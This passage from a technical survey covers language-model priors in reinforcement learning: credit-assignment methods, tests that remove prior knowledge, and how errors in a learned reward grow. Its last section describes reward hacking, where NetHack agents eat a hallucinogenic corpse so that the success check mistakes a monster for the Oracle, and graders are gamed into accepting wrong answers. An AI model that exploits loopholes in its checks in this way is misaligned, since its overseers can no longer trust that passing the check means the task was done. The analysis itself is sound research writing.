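| Step forward | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 | −0.56 |
| Turn | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.41 | −0.05 |

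If several episodes start from the same situation and action, RICL averages the estimates.

### What the theorem leaves open

The paper supports this conversion with a theorem. For any two policies that give every action a nonzero probability, there is a reward function under which the log-ratio equals the advantage up to a constant for each state. The published proof uses a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards varied behaviour, but a simpler argument works for the ordinary definition of advantage.

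If we use the advantages in the last column as the rewards, every state has a value of zero under the agent's original policy, because the advantages in each state average zero under that policy. An action's advantage is then its immediate reward, the number in the table.

The theorem also holds for bad advice. If the reflector had told the agent to walk away from the key, a reward for walking away would explain the new probabilities just as exactly. The theorem shows that the log-ratio is an advantage for some reward, not necessarily the task's reward. Only experiments can show whether the two rewards agree.

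### A corridor with known advantages

The researchers tested this in a corridor of ten cells, with a key at the left end and a locked door at the right. The task is small enough that they could calculate the true advantages exactly. RICL's estimates were accurate with about 10 trajectories (recorded stretches of play). Monte Carlo estimation, which averaged the returns after each action and used no prior knowledge, needed about 1,000 for similar accuracy. RICL's errors also varied less across the eight trials.

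This is direct evidence that the advice can point towards the task's own reward. However, the task is a very familiar kind of puzzle, and the agent's prompt includes the goal, the door's location and whether the agent has the key. The Monte Carlo method also estimated each situation separately, and a method that shared information between neighbouring cells would probably have needed fewer than 1,000 trajectories.

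In a second test, the researchers looked for the states that matter most. According to the true advantages, these were the cell where the agent should pick up the key and an earlier cell where it should move towards the key but often did not. RICL found both. When the researchers asked a language model to name the critical state in each of 1,000 trajectories, it named only the pickup cell. The earlier cell matters because of this agent's habits, so general knowledge of keys and doors is not enough to find it. RICL takes those habits into account because it measures how much the advice changes the agent's choices.

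Advice is also more useful in the situation that prompted it. In BabyAI, a set of grid tasks with written instructions, an agent's accuracy in choosing an expert's action was 7.2% higher with advice from the same trajectory than with advice from a different one.

### Learning from the advice

RICOL, the training method built on RICL, updates the agent's weights so that it no longer needs the advice. The target for each action is proportional to

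(probability without advice)^(1−α) × (probability with advice)^α

where α sets how far the agent moves. In the example above, α = 0.5 would raise the probability of picking up the key from 0.2 to 0.38, instead of all the way to 0.6. With a single piece of advice, the advantage cancels out of this calculation. RICOL is then teaching the agent to act without the advice more as it would act with it.

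The main experiments tested RICOL on four BabyAI tasks: going to an object, picking one up, doing both in sequence, and opening a door. The agent was Llama 3.2 3B and the reflector was GPT-4o mini. The baselines used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train small networks from scratch and to train a 3-billion-parameter language model. RICOL reached comparable performance with about 50 times fewer environment steps than the small networks and about 10 times fewer than the language model. It also outperformed GPT-4o mini playing by itself, which succeeded at most 40% of the time on each task.

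RICOL saves environment steps but requires more computation. On the two longer tasks, it trained for almost 10 hours on two A40 graphics processors, while PPO with small networks took 3 to 4 hours on one older and cheaper card. RICOL is therefore worthwhile when each environment step is slow or expensive.

The final success rates also don't come from the advice alone. According to a figure caption, the researchers switched after a fixed period to a second stage, which used the environment's real rewards as the advantage. The reflector helped the agent reach a level where it could learn from the sparse reward, but the published curves don't show how well the agent would have done without that reward.

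A comparison with training on whole-episode rewards gives clearer evidence that judging individual steps helps. Training on whole-episode rewards was competitive only on the task of going to an object, where the untrained agent already succeeded 25% of the time. On the other three tasks, the agent succeeded too rarely to learn from those rewards.

To measure how much wrong advice RICOL can tolerate, another experiment replaced the reflector with fixed sentences telling the agent to keep or change its last action, and made a chosen share of them wrong. RICOL still learned well when 70% were correct. The experiment tested only going to an object, and the errors were random, which makes them easier to average out than consistent mistakes.

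### Step credit without a judge

RICOL computes the probability of every possible action, which is easy with six moves but impossible when an action can be any piece of text. Agents that browse the web or write programs need other methods. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026. It classifies 56 as proposing a method and 13 as related work. Many of these methods use no judge, so they are baselines that a method with a judge has to beat.

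The usual starting point is GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts succeed, every step in the successful ones gets an advantage of 1.73 and every step in the failures gets −0.58.

Monte Carlo methods estimate the credit for each step by continuing the attempt many times from the points before and after it. If 2 of 10 continuations succeed from the point before a command and 7 of 10 from the point after it, the command appears to have raised the chance of success by 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.19. An attempt with 50 steps would need about 500 continuations. VinePPO, which uses this approach for mathematical reasoning, improved on ordinary PPO in its paper's own tests. A mathematical solution can be restarted from the text written so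 far, but a web agent would also need to restore the state of the website. AgentPRM avoids repeated continuations by training a network to predict the value of each turn. According to Zhang, AgentPRM reports eight times the sample efficiency of training on Monte Carlo labels.

GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state in attempts the agent has already made. If four attempts reach the same web page, and the two that click one link succeed while the other two fail, clicking that link gets a positive advantage. This needs no extra attempts and no judge, but it works only where attempts pass through the same state.

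### Asking what success makes more likely

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares an action's probability before and after the outcome is known. By Bayes' rule,

P(action | state, success) / P(action | state) = P(success | state, action) / P(success | state)

In the key-room example from the first section, the agent picks up the key 10% of the time. It succeeds in 11% of episodes when it picks up the key and in 2% overall, a ratio of 5.5, so 55% of the successful episodes include the pickup. The advantage is the state's value times the ratio minus one, or 0.02 × (5.5 − 1) = 0.09, as before.

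Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own language model to estimate this ratio. Their method is called HCAPO:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task.
2. For each step, the program adds the successful outcome to the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to the action it took. The model writes nothing new, so this is quick.
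3. The program takes the fifth root of this probability, averaged geometrically over the action's tokens, and divides it by the average for all steps in the attempt. It limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2.
4. It multiplies this ratio by the attempt's discounted reward, standardises the product and adds it to the GRPO advantage.

(Zhang describes HCAPO as generating alternative continuations, but the published method only scores the action taken.)

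The third step departs from Bayes' rule. The denominator should be the probability of the same action without knowledge of the outcome. Tan and colleagues point out that this probability equals an average of the hindsight probabilities over all possible outcomes, but HCAPO averages over different steps of one attempt. An invented attempt with two steps, each a single token long, shows the difference.

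| | Routine action | Decisive action |
|---|---|---|
| Probability without the outcome | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Probability with the outcome | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Ratio by Bayes' rule | 1 | 4 |
| HCAPO's ratio | 1.09 | 0.91 |

Knowing the outcome makes the decisive action four times as likely and leaves the probability of the routine one unchanged. HCAPO still gives the routine action more credit because the model assigns it a higher probability. Another rule removes negative hindsight signals from successful attempts, which would keep the decisive action from being penalized but would not give it the credit it deserves.

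HCAPO also cannot pick out good steps in a failed attempt, because the reward is 0 and so the product in the fourth step is 0 whatever the ratio.

### What the hindsight scores add

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. With the larger model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, GRPO on 77.6% and GiGPO on 90.8%. On WebShop, HCAPO succeeded on 73.8%, GRPO on 66.1% and GiGPO on 72.8%. HCAPO's advantage over GRPO is large, but its advantage over GiGPO is smaller than the variation between training runs. The scoring took only 8.3% of training time.

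With the smaller model, success on ALFWorld rose from 72.8% to 87.0% as the weight of the hindsight term increased from 0 to 1. The term helps, but it includes a discount as well as the model's judgement. With HCAPO's discount factor of 0.95, a reward at the end of a 20-step attempt counts for only 38% of its value at the first step, whereas the judgement can change a step's value by at most 20% either way. The published tests do not include a version with every ratio fixed at 1, which would show how much the judgement itself contributes.

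The model readily credited the final action, such as cleaning an object, but sometimes gave low scores to the preparation, such as walking to a place or opening a container. Tan and colleagues corrected this by averaging each step's value with the next step's. This raised the 7B model's success rate on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9%, but the 1.5B model's only from 87.0% to 87.2%.

### The same ratio from counting

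Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, estimate the hindsight ratio without asking a language model anything. If each action always has the same result, the ratio is simply the chance of success from the next state divided by the chance from the current one. GraphHCA pools the eight attempts into a graph, merges identical states, and works backwards from the ends to estimate each state's chance of success. The credit for a step is

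log(chance of success after the step) − log(chance of success before it)

Suppose all eight attempts pass through one room. Four of them pick up a key there, and two of those four succeed. The other four attempts all fail. Picking up the key raises the estimated chance of success from 0.25 to 0.5, so it earns a credit of log(0.5/0.25), or about 0.69. (The actual method also discounts longer routes.) The two attempts that picked up the key but later failed also get this credit, which HCAPO could not give them.

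The table compares success rates for the 7B model in the two papers.

| Method | ALFWorld, Tan and colleagues | WebShop, Tan and colleagues | ALFWorld, Zhu and colleagues | WebShop, Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% | 73.4% | 75.4% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% | 93.8% | 82.0% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% | same figure | same figure |
| HCAPO with averaging | 96.9% | not tested | not included | not included |
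| GraphHCA | – | – | 96.9% | 82.4% |

GraphHCA ranks first in its own paper, but Zhu and colleagues take HCAPO's figures from its original paper and leave out the better version, which ties with GraphHCA on ALFWorld. GRPO's results on WebShop differ by 9.3 points between the two papers, more than HCAPO's 7.7-point gain over GRPO. Tan and colleagues took their GRPO and GiGPO results from earlier publications. Small differences between methods are therefore weak evidence that one is better.

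The large differences are more reliable. In both papers, giving each step its own credit works much better on ALFWorld than giving every step in an attempt the same credit. The language model's judgement does not seem necessary for this gain, since GiGPO and GraphHCA achieve similar results by comparing attempts. Both methods also need little computing time. GraphHCA's calculations take about 0.14 seconds per training round, compared with about 10 seconds for HCAPO's scoring.

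Both benchmarks suit counting, because eight attempts at the same household task often pass through identical states. When only one attempt reaches a state, GraphHCA's step credit is zero and only the GRPO advantage remains. This would happen much more often in programming, where two attempts rarely produce the same files. A language model's judgement may help more there, but these experiments do not test that.

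### Critics that write assessments

Other methods ask a language model for an explicit verdict on each step. Zhang describes several, which differ mainly in what the critic knows:

| Method | Critic | Information beyond the agent's own |
|---|---|---|
| CAPO | the model in training, or a prompted version of it | none required |
| CriticSearch | a separate model with fixed weights | the whole attempt and the correct answer |
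| SWEET-RL | a critic trained for the purpose | the correct answer and later events |

In CAPO, the model that solves a problem also acts as the critic. It writes a comment on each step of its solution, and the program converts the comments into step rewards. This needs no second model, but a model that cannot detect a mistake when solving a problem may also miss it when grading. Zhang warns that the model may systematically overrate its own steps.

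CriticSearch, which trains agents to answer questions by searching, makes steps easier to judge by giving the critic the correct answer. Suppose a question asks where the director of a certain film was born, and the agent first searches for the film and then for its lead actor. Given the director's birthplace, the critic can judge that the first search brought the agent closer to the answer and the second did not. It therefore relies less on general knowledge than CALM's judge does. The method reportedly made training faster and more stable on questions that combine several facts. It works only in training, and only on tasks with known answers.

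The gains from judging single steps seem moderate where Zhang gives figures. TARL, which uses a language model to judge each turn of an agent that uses tools, raised the share of tasks passed on the benchmark τ-bench by more than 6% over strong reinforcement learning baselines. Its training also included mathematics problems, so the judge may not account for the whole gain. An agent may also learn to get higher scores from a judge without doing the task better.

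A critic that knows how an attempt ended may misjudge its steps. It may penalize a search that found nothing, even if searching was the most sensible choice at the time, or reward a lucky guess as if it were a wise decision. Zhang notes that most methods don't separate a bad decision from a lack of information. One method, C3, estimates what would have happened if the agent had replaced a turn with some default action. If an attempt succeeded and the model estimates a 40% chance of success with the default action instead, the turn gets a credit of 0.6. But the 40% is a guess, and a different default action would change it.

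Zhang therefore classes such scores as proxies unless researchers have checked them against real reruns. Rerunning every step in training would take too much compute, but rerunning a sample would show whether the critic can at least tell if a step helped or hurt. Zhang also read 42 of the papers in full and found that only 10 reported results from repeated training runs.

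## Tests that remove or reverse the prior knowledge

An agent trained with a language model's help can improve for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. Eureka trains up to 80 policies in a run and keeps the best, which would help even if the average reward function were mediocre. A reward at every step can be easier to learn from than one at the end, whatever its source. The prompt may also contain part of the answer, as when GPT-4o's prompt for HumanoidStandup included an instruction to avoid excessive torque. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, finds that the reward functions from three methods, including Text2Reward, match or surpass those of human experts, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the model's knowledge from these other causes.

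A better test leaves the task's dynamics alone and changes only what the model can know about them.

| Change | Example in the key room |
|---|---|
| Remove the knowledge | call the key "object A" and the door "object B" |
| Reverse it | show the model a picture in which the key looks like lava |
| Make it irrelevant | invent a task that no published text describes |

Renaming the key doesn't affect an ordinary learning algorithm, which doesn't use the names. The language model also does about as much work as before. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time alone, 80% with the model's help, and 50% with the model's help after the renaming. Then half of the 60-point gain depended on the names, and the rest came from something else, such as a denser signal or knowledge that the model recovered without the names.

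### Changing only the pictures

Sharony, Jurgenson and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-Guided Experience Replay*, came close to this ideal. Many algorithms store the agent's past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from each step several times. The simplest version picks steps at random. *Prioritised replay* favours steps where the agent's value estimate was furthest off. Sharony and colleagues' method, VLM-RB, also uses a small vision-language model, which watches clips of 32 frames and judges whether the agent visibly succeeds at something. The priority of a step is

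priority = judgement (1 or 0) × size of the error in the value estimate

The share of steps that the program picks by priority rises from zero to 50% over the first half of training, and it picks the rest at random. The judgement never becomes a reward, so it changes how often the agent revisits a step but not what the agent is trying to achieve. The prompt is general and does not name the task's goal, so hints in it are unlikely to explain any gain.

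The agent reads the game's symbolic state, not its pictures, so the researchers could alter the pictures shown to the vision-language model without changing the agent's input. In a misleading version of the key-and-door game, they swapped the images of objects, so keys looked like lava and doors like boxes. In an abstract version, they replaced every object's image with a high-contrast pattern. Both versions slowed learning and lowered the final success rate. With the abstract patterns, the agent did no better than with ordinary prioritised replay, which uses no vision-language model.

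This is good evidence that the gain came from recognising keys, doors and goals. The model, prompt and kind of clips were the same, so extra computation cannot explain the difference. The model might have failed on the abstract patterns because it could not perceive them well, rather than because it had no relevant knowledge. But that explanation fits the misleading version less well, since its objects were still ordinary game images.

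The altered pictures could also have changed how many clips the model labelled as successes. Another experiment mostly controlled for this. The researchers turned a chosen share of the positive labels into negative ones and promoted an equal number of negative clips where they could. On the 16 × 16 key room, five agents per setting reached these success rates:

| Positive labels replaced | Success rate |
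|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 96% |
| 25% | 100% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 75% | 44% |

Agents that replayed steps at random reached 20%. At the 50% level, the total number of positive labels fell by at most 4%, so the loss came mainly from labelling the wrong clips. Results at the two highest levels varied greatly between runs, with standard errors of 20 to 24 points. The labelling errors were random, as in the test of RICOL with wrong advice.

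VLM-RB also limits the harm from bad model judgments. It still draws half of each batch at random, so a step that the model rates as worthless keeps at least half of its usual chance of being replayed. Random sampling also matters early in training. When the program relied on priorities alone from the start, the agent failed to learn the task even with the correct pictures.

### Reversing the colours in Wordle

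In an early test of this kind, Kwon and colleagues shuffled the payoffs, which lowered GPT-3's accuracy for most objectives. Klissarov and colleagues similarly changed the color code in Wordle and called the result Eldrow. In ordinary Wordle, green marks a correct letter in the correct place, yellow a correct letter in the wrong place, and black a letter that is not in the word. If green and black were swapped, for instance, a row of green would mean that none of the letters were in the word, but a model relying on the usual rules would treat the word as solved.

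The reward learned from the language model's preferences correlated almost perfectly with the optimal value function on ordinary Wordle, but very poorly on Eldrow, which changes the rules. The model's perplexity was 6.97 on a description of the new rules, compared with 5.06 on the usual ones. The researchers considered this gap small enough to try the simplest remedy, putting hints about the new rules in the prompt. The correlation recovered to its level on ordinary Wordle.

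The word "prior" covers both facts about a task, such as the meaning of green, and a general ability to compare situations once the facts are known. The recovery shows that only the facts were wrong in Eldrow, and that the prompt could replace them. This is encouraging for unfamiliar tasks, provided that somebody knows which rules are unusual and writes them down, since a model can apply the old rules without any sign that it needs the hint.

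The test measured only correlation with a value function, not the success of an agent trained on the reward. The standard Wordle prompt explains what each colour means. If the version without hints kept that explanation, the prompt contradicted the game, and the poor result reflects bad instructions as well as bad prior knowledge.

Fine-tuning PaliGemma on about 100 captions for the MetaWorld sweeping task was the opposite test, since it added missing knowledge. The agent's learning problem stayed the same, so the improvement over 15% success came from PaliGemma judging the task better. It is less clear whether PaliGemma needed facts about this scene or only practice with simulated images. Training it on 100 captions from an unrelated task would have shown which.

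### Removing names and descriptions

A language model can also write a program that predicts how a task works, including its rewards, and a planner can choose actions by simulating them in that program. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, built a method of this kind called Pinductor:

1. The language model, usually Qwen 3.6 Plus, reads ten recorded attempts at a task and a code interface that lists the parts of the state.
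2. It writes functions for the starting state, the effects of actions, the agent's observations and the reward.
3. A program scores how well the first three predict the recorded observations. The language model also receives examples of errors, including wrong rewards, and revises the code.
4. The agent plays three episodes, and the model can revise the code after each.

When Six and colleagues replaced meaningful names of environments and objects with less informative labels, Pinductor's performance fell across the MiniGrid tasks. The performance of POMDP Coder, a related method, fell less and improved on some tasks. POMDP Coder learns from the game's full hidden state, so it may need the names less. Six and colleagues also suggest that removing a suggestive name can remove a misleading idea, though some of the pattern may be noise.

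Even after the renaming, Pinductor's outputs mentioned MiniGrid in 48 of 50 runs, and POMDP Coder's did in 35 of 50. The drop in performance may therefore understate how much the method depends on prior knowledge. Six and colleagues caution that they counted mentions and did not test whether the model relied on recognising the benchmark. The standard interface also uses names such as "MinigridState", and the model could have copied any that survived the renaming.

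A further experiment removed the ordinary-language description of the task. The table compares average rewards with those of a tabular method, which counts what followed each action and uses no language model. The tabular method also had access to the hidden state.

| Task | Pinductor, full description | Pinductor, no description | Tabular, 10 recordings | Tabular, 1,000 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
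| Corners | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Four rooms | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Lava | 0.59 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Unlock | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The description accounts for much of Pinductor's success, and for all of it on Lava. Without it, Pinductor still beat the tabular method on three of the four tasks when both used the same recordings. Six and colleagues write that it did so on every task, but their figures for Lava show the opposite. The results without a description come from only nine episodes per task. Six and colleagues describe this condition as free of every semantic cue, but the levels they tested concern the description, and the standard code interface separately labels objects as "key", "lava" and "goal".

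In a stricter test, run three times on each of seven tasks, the model was given only actions and observations, with no description, rewards or environment name, and was asked to explain what was going on. In six of the tasks, it always worked out the structure of the observations and the roles of the actions. In the key-and-door task, it usually identified the key and the door's states from how they behaved. It never recognised lava as a hazard, because the data did not show that touching it ended the episode. It also never recognised MineSweeper, and one of its guesses was a card-matching game.

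These answers show why part of a gain may remain after names are removed. A model can work out what an object is from what it does, if the recordings show enough. But the researchers judged the answers qualitatively, and the numerical codes for the objects stayed the same, so the model might still have recognised a familiar format.

### Memorised benchmarks

A model could do well in the key room because its training data included MiniGrid's source code or because it has learned that keys generally open doors. Both count as prior knowledge, but only the general rule would help in an unpublished game. Most standard benchmarks and their reward code are public, so they may be in the training data of any model trained after their release.

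Six and colleagues argue that their results do not come from recall alone, because revising the code helped so much. A single reply from the language model led to a win in 8% of episodes on Lava and 5% on Four rooms, whereas the full method won 83% and 80%. The Four rooms result is weaker evidence than it looks, because in 40 of 49 cases the single reply already contained exactly the right rules for actions, observations and rewards. The later revisions must have improved something else, perhaps the guess about the starting state, which this check did not cover.

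Results on Block, a stacking puzzle that the researchers programmed themselves, suggest that the model can write perfect code in a single reply without having memorised the program. The agent in Block sees only the stack in front of it and the block it holds. When the researchers sent the same request 50 times, 36% of the replies contained exactly the right rules for Block, compared with 34% to 40% for three of the MiniGrid tasks. A separate count gave much higher figures, which were also similar for Block and those three tasks. The model could therefore write correct rules about as often for a new program as for a published one, although stacking blocks is a very old problem in AI.

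Qu and colleagues invented a task, Triangle Area, to rule out memorisation in LaRe. GPT-4o cannot have copied a reward function for this exact task from a published benchmark. Three agents move on a plane with three obstacles and must make the triangle they form as large as possible without hitting anything. LaRe again did about as well as agents trained on the true step rewards.

The pieces are familiar, though. The task uses the same particle world as two of the earlier games, one of which also penalises collisions. Its main objective has a textbook formula:

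area = ½ |x₁(y₂ − y₃) + x₂(y₃ − y₁) + x₃(y₁ − y₂)|

LaRe's prompts describe the objective and the meaning of the observations, which include the agents' positions, so GPT-4o only has to connect the two. The Triangle Area result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o is not copying a stored solution, but it does not show how LaRe performs when the model lacks the relevant concepts. Giving GPT-4o the same numbers without their meanings, or with two of the meanings swapped, would have tested how much LaRe depends on those meanings.

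### When the data cannot correct the prior

Block also includes a case that the prior and the data leave open. In the real game, if the agent tries to move the gripper past the edge of the row, the gripper stays where it is. A program in which the gripper reappears at the other end would fit the recordings equally well, because the agent never tries this move in the 780 recorded steps. In eight of ten runs, the code revised on these recordings had the right rule, and in the other two it had the wrong one.

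Six and colleagues point out that the eight successes are not evidence of learning from data, since the model may favour the more common rule. In a version of Block where the gripper did wrap around, the same preference would presumably have produced eight failures. Episodes planned with the right rules earned an average of 0.257, and those planned with the wrong one earned nothing. The model kept the wrong rule through further play in both runs that began with it. In three other runs, it introduced the wrong rule while revising its code, and it later corrected the mistake in only one of them.

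Some false beliefs do less harm because they don't change the best action. On Lava, half of the final programs modeled lava as impossible to enter, when entering it is possible and ends the episode. Agents with this mistake averaged 0.457, compared with 0.514 for those with the correct rules, and avoiding the lava is best under either rule. On Block, however, the planner chose an imaginary shortcut because it looked better than the real route. A test with altered knowledge should therefore change something that affects the best action, or a method may appear more robust than it is.

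### A fixed prior in a long game

Prior knowledge that helps at the start can become a limitation later. Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, studied this in text adventures, where the agent reads descriptions and chooses among commands. Their agent learns a world model from play and uses it to search through possible futures. A language model influences only the first move of each search, by supplying half of the probability:

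P(action) = 0.5 × P(action, world model) + 0.5 × P(action, language model)

In one example, the agent kept entering and leaving a closet. The world model still favoured the closet, but the language model gave most of its probability to going west, back to the hallway, and combining the probabilities broke the loop.

In the full method, the language model also learns from the world model's value estimates. Xiong and colleagues compared this with a variant whose language model stayed fixed. The fixed model helped early on, particularly in the long game *Zork*, but progress then levelled off. It did poorly even in a simpler detective game. They attribute this to a mismatch between general knowledge and the particular game that matters more as the agent improves. They generally ran failed variants only once, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

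In the main experiments, which used three runs per game, PriorZero did better than the same planner without a language model. These experiments do not show how much of the gain came from prior knowledge, because PriorZero also adds a model with 3 billion parameters and trains it during play, and no version changed the games' names or rules. *Zork* is also famous, and complete walkthroughs have been public for decades. A version of *Zork* with renamed places and objects would be a useful control.

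### Where priors help most

The best-supported condition is that rewards are sparse and the task is hard to solve by chance. Sharony and colleagues tested VLM-RB on key rooms of three sizes and on three increasingly long tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each figure is the highest success rate reached during training, averaged over two learning algorithms with five runs each.

| Task | Random replay | Prioritised replay | VLM-RB |
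|---|---|---|---|
| Key room, 8 × 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Key room, 12 × 12 | 62% | 82% | 100% |
| Key room, 16 × 16 | 24% | 48% | 92% |
| Robot arm, task 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot arm, task 4 | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| Robot arm, task 5 | 36% | 53% | 89% |

Every method succeeded on the easiest tasks, so the model's judgement could not improve the final result there, but it still shortened training. On the smallest key room, VLM-RB matched random replay's best result after 139,000 steps, while random replay took 178,000. The results across two kinds of task, together with the altered-picture test, are fairly strong evidence that the model's judgement helps. However, the altered-picture test covers only the key-and-door game, and the robot agents also started with ten expert demonstrations.

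Priors also help most when the agent has little experience of its own. Six and colleagues compared Pinductor after three episodes of play to DreamerV3 after 1,000, and gave both the same ten recordings. DreamerV3 is a general algorithm that learns a world model as a neural network. Pinductor scored higher on Lava (0.59 against 0.26) and lower on Unlock (0.36 against 0.62), and the two were close on most other tasks. Pinductor needed far less experience, but not all of that saving comes from prior knowledge, because the two methods also represent the world and plan differently. On BabyAI, PriorZero and its baseline both trained for much longer, and PriorZero's final average was 0.82 against the baseline's 0.79. The gap was much larger on one level that combines several subtasks, where PriorZero reached 0.96 and the baseline learned nothing useful.

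The evidence on meaningful variable names is mixed. *Text2Touch* (2025), which trains a robot hand to manipulate objects by touch, used Eureka's prompt in an environment with more than 70 variables. The language models often wrote invalid code or confused variable types until the researchers listed every variable's name and type. This shows that a model needs to know which variables exist, but the failures were programming errors, not misunderstandings of the task. In Six and colleagues' Block puzzle, giving the code's classes generic names did not detectably change how often the model wrote the right rules. Replacing the description with a neutral sentence lowered the rate from 36% to 10%, though with only ten attempts. Names seem to matter when they carry information missing elsewhere in the prompt.

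Larger models do not always supply a more useful prior. Replacing VLM-RB's 1-billion-parameter judge with versions three or eight times as large did not consistently improve results, perhaps because recognising that an agent has opened a door needs little more than adequate vision. In PriorZero, a 7-billion-parameter model learned *Zork* faster than the 3-billion-parameter one, but its results on the detective game varied more. A larger model also helped Motif in NetHack, where judging a message requires much more specialised knowledge.

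Finally, the task should work as the model's training text would suggest. The results with altered colours in Wordle, shuffled payoffs and the edge of the Block puzzle all support this, and hints in the prompt fixed the failure in Wordle. All three are small games with simple rules. None of these tests changes the physics of a robot task, for example by weakening gravity or reversing a motor's direction, while leaving the model's description unchanged. It is reasonable to expect that ordinary dynamics matter for robots too, but there is little direct evidence for this.

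## What happens when an agent optimises a mistaken reward

A reward function can be almost entirely correct on test data and still teach an agent the wrong behaviour. Test data contain each state in a fixed proportion, but an agent chooses which states to visit, and training steers it toward those with high reward. If the reward function overrates a state, the agent visits it more and more often as training continues.

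### How a small error grows

Suppose a reward model is correct everywhere except in one corner of a room, where it gives 0.3 per step although the true reward is 0. The agent can do useful work, which earns 0.1 per step, or stand in the corner. An episode lasts 100 steps, with no discounting.

| Behaviour | Total by the learned reward | Total by the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 10 | 10 |
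| Standing in the corner | 30 | 0 |

If the corner makes up 1% of the test data, the average error on that data is 0.003 per step, or 0.3 per episode. An agent that maximises the learned reward moves to the corner, and the error rises to 30 per episode. If the learned reward for the corner had been too low by the same amount, the agent would have stayed away and lost nothing.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports this kind of growth in language models trained on automatically graded answers. The grader also accepted wrong answers close to the correct number. During training, the share of wrong answers that earned a reward rose to nearly 100%. A grader that accepted errors on only one side of the correct number made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse results. This was probably because it pushed the models to overestimate or underestimate. A source of reward with a lower error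 rate before training can therefore produce worse results.

Potential-based shaping removes most of the incentive to stay in the corner. If the 0.3 is a potential and γ = 0.99, the agent gains about 0.3 on entering, loses 0.003 for each step it stays, and loses 0.3 on leaving. In Müller and Kudenko's door task, agents still learned when every label was wrong. Potential-based shaping protects only against errors in the added reward, not against flaws in the task's own reward.

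Fitting the reward to real returns protects against such mistakes in a different way. In LaRe, a decoder would predict a total of 30 for an episode in the corner, where the true total is 0. The squared error of 900 would push the corner's reward down in the next round of training, so by going to the corner the agent produces the data that corrects the reward. Qu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since LaRe did better than a variant in which GPT-4o wrote the complete reward. However, they did not introduce a known error to test whether the decoder would remove it, and a decoder cannot correct anything that the returns don't measure.

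### Preferences that go out of date

Klissarov and colleagues found that the NetHack prompt that replaced Motif's count of repeated messages worked only when the language model compared situations from the agent's current experience and the reward also depended on recent history.

When the researchers gathered the preferences once and then froze them, performance collapsed. They think this happened because the agent's policy changed often. A reward model trained on old episodes then has to score situations that those episodes never contained. Their mathematical argument supports this explanation, since part of the agent's shortfall depends on how far the reward overrates the states that the current policy visits. A reward fitted only to old data can therefore become "stale".

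Performance was equally poor when the reward depended only on the current observation. Opening a door may be progress the first time, but if the reward does not depend on earlier observations, the agent receives the same amount the tenth time.

Refreshing the preferences prevented the collapse in this experiment. Refreshing may matter less when something else limits repetition, since Motif did well with a fixed dataset when the count was in place, and ONI, which labels current experience, did not clearly outperform it.

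### The imaginary Oracle

Motif's agents succeeded in the Oracle task largely by exploiting a loophole. The Oracle lives deep in the dungeon, yet Klissarov and colleagues saw that agents trained on Motif's reward and the game's reward together almost never left the first level. These agents had learned the following routine:

1. Survive for thousands of turns until a yellow mold, a particular kind of monster, appears.
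2. Kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Approach another monster without attacking it, even if it attacks.
4. Keep going until the hallucination makes that monster look like the Oracle.

The program that checks for success looks only at how a nearby character appears, so it pays the full reward.

The researchers use the term *misalignment by composition* for cases where two rewards that lead to acceptable behaviour separately lead to unintended behaviour together. That describes what they observed, but the game's reward already contained the loophole. Agents trained on it alone never found the Oracle by any route, so the results don't show whether they would have exploited the loophole. Motif's reward taught the agent to survive long enough to reach it. A stronger agent trained only on the game's reward could presumably have found it too.

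Two further results support this reading. When the researchers changed the task so that success during a hallucination did not count, Motif's agents still did well, though with a lower success rate. When the prompt was reworded with almost the same meaning, the agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. Fixing the task's success check is more dependable than rewording the prompt, since nobody could have predicted the effect of the wording by reading the two prompts. Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it preserves the best policies under the task's reward, including any that exploit loopholes.

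### Wrong rewards and missed rewards

A judge can reward behaviour that doesn't deserve it (a *false positive*) or fail to reward behaviour that does (a *false negative*). In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that false positives do more harm. They studied rewards based on the similarity between an agent's behaviour and written instructions. These rewards were often high even when the agent had completed only half of an instruction or done the steps in the wrong order.

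To separate the effect of errors from other weaknesses of the model, researchers wrote artificial rewards for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must collect a key and leave through a door. A program read the player's position and rewarded each step of a walkthrough. In some versions, it also rewarded positions that were only near the right place, or accepted the steps in any order. Most agents also received a curiosity bonus.

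| Rewards during training | Learning speed (area under the curve) | Reached the exit |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% |
| Correct steps | 0.29 | 100% |
| Curiosity | 0.55 | 100% |
| Curiosity and correct steps | 0.61 | 100% |
| Curiosity, with small rewards for near misses | 0.18 | 73% |
| Curiosity, with steps rewarded in any order | 0.05 | 17% |

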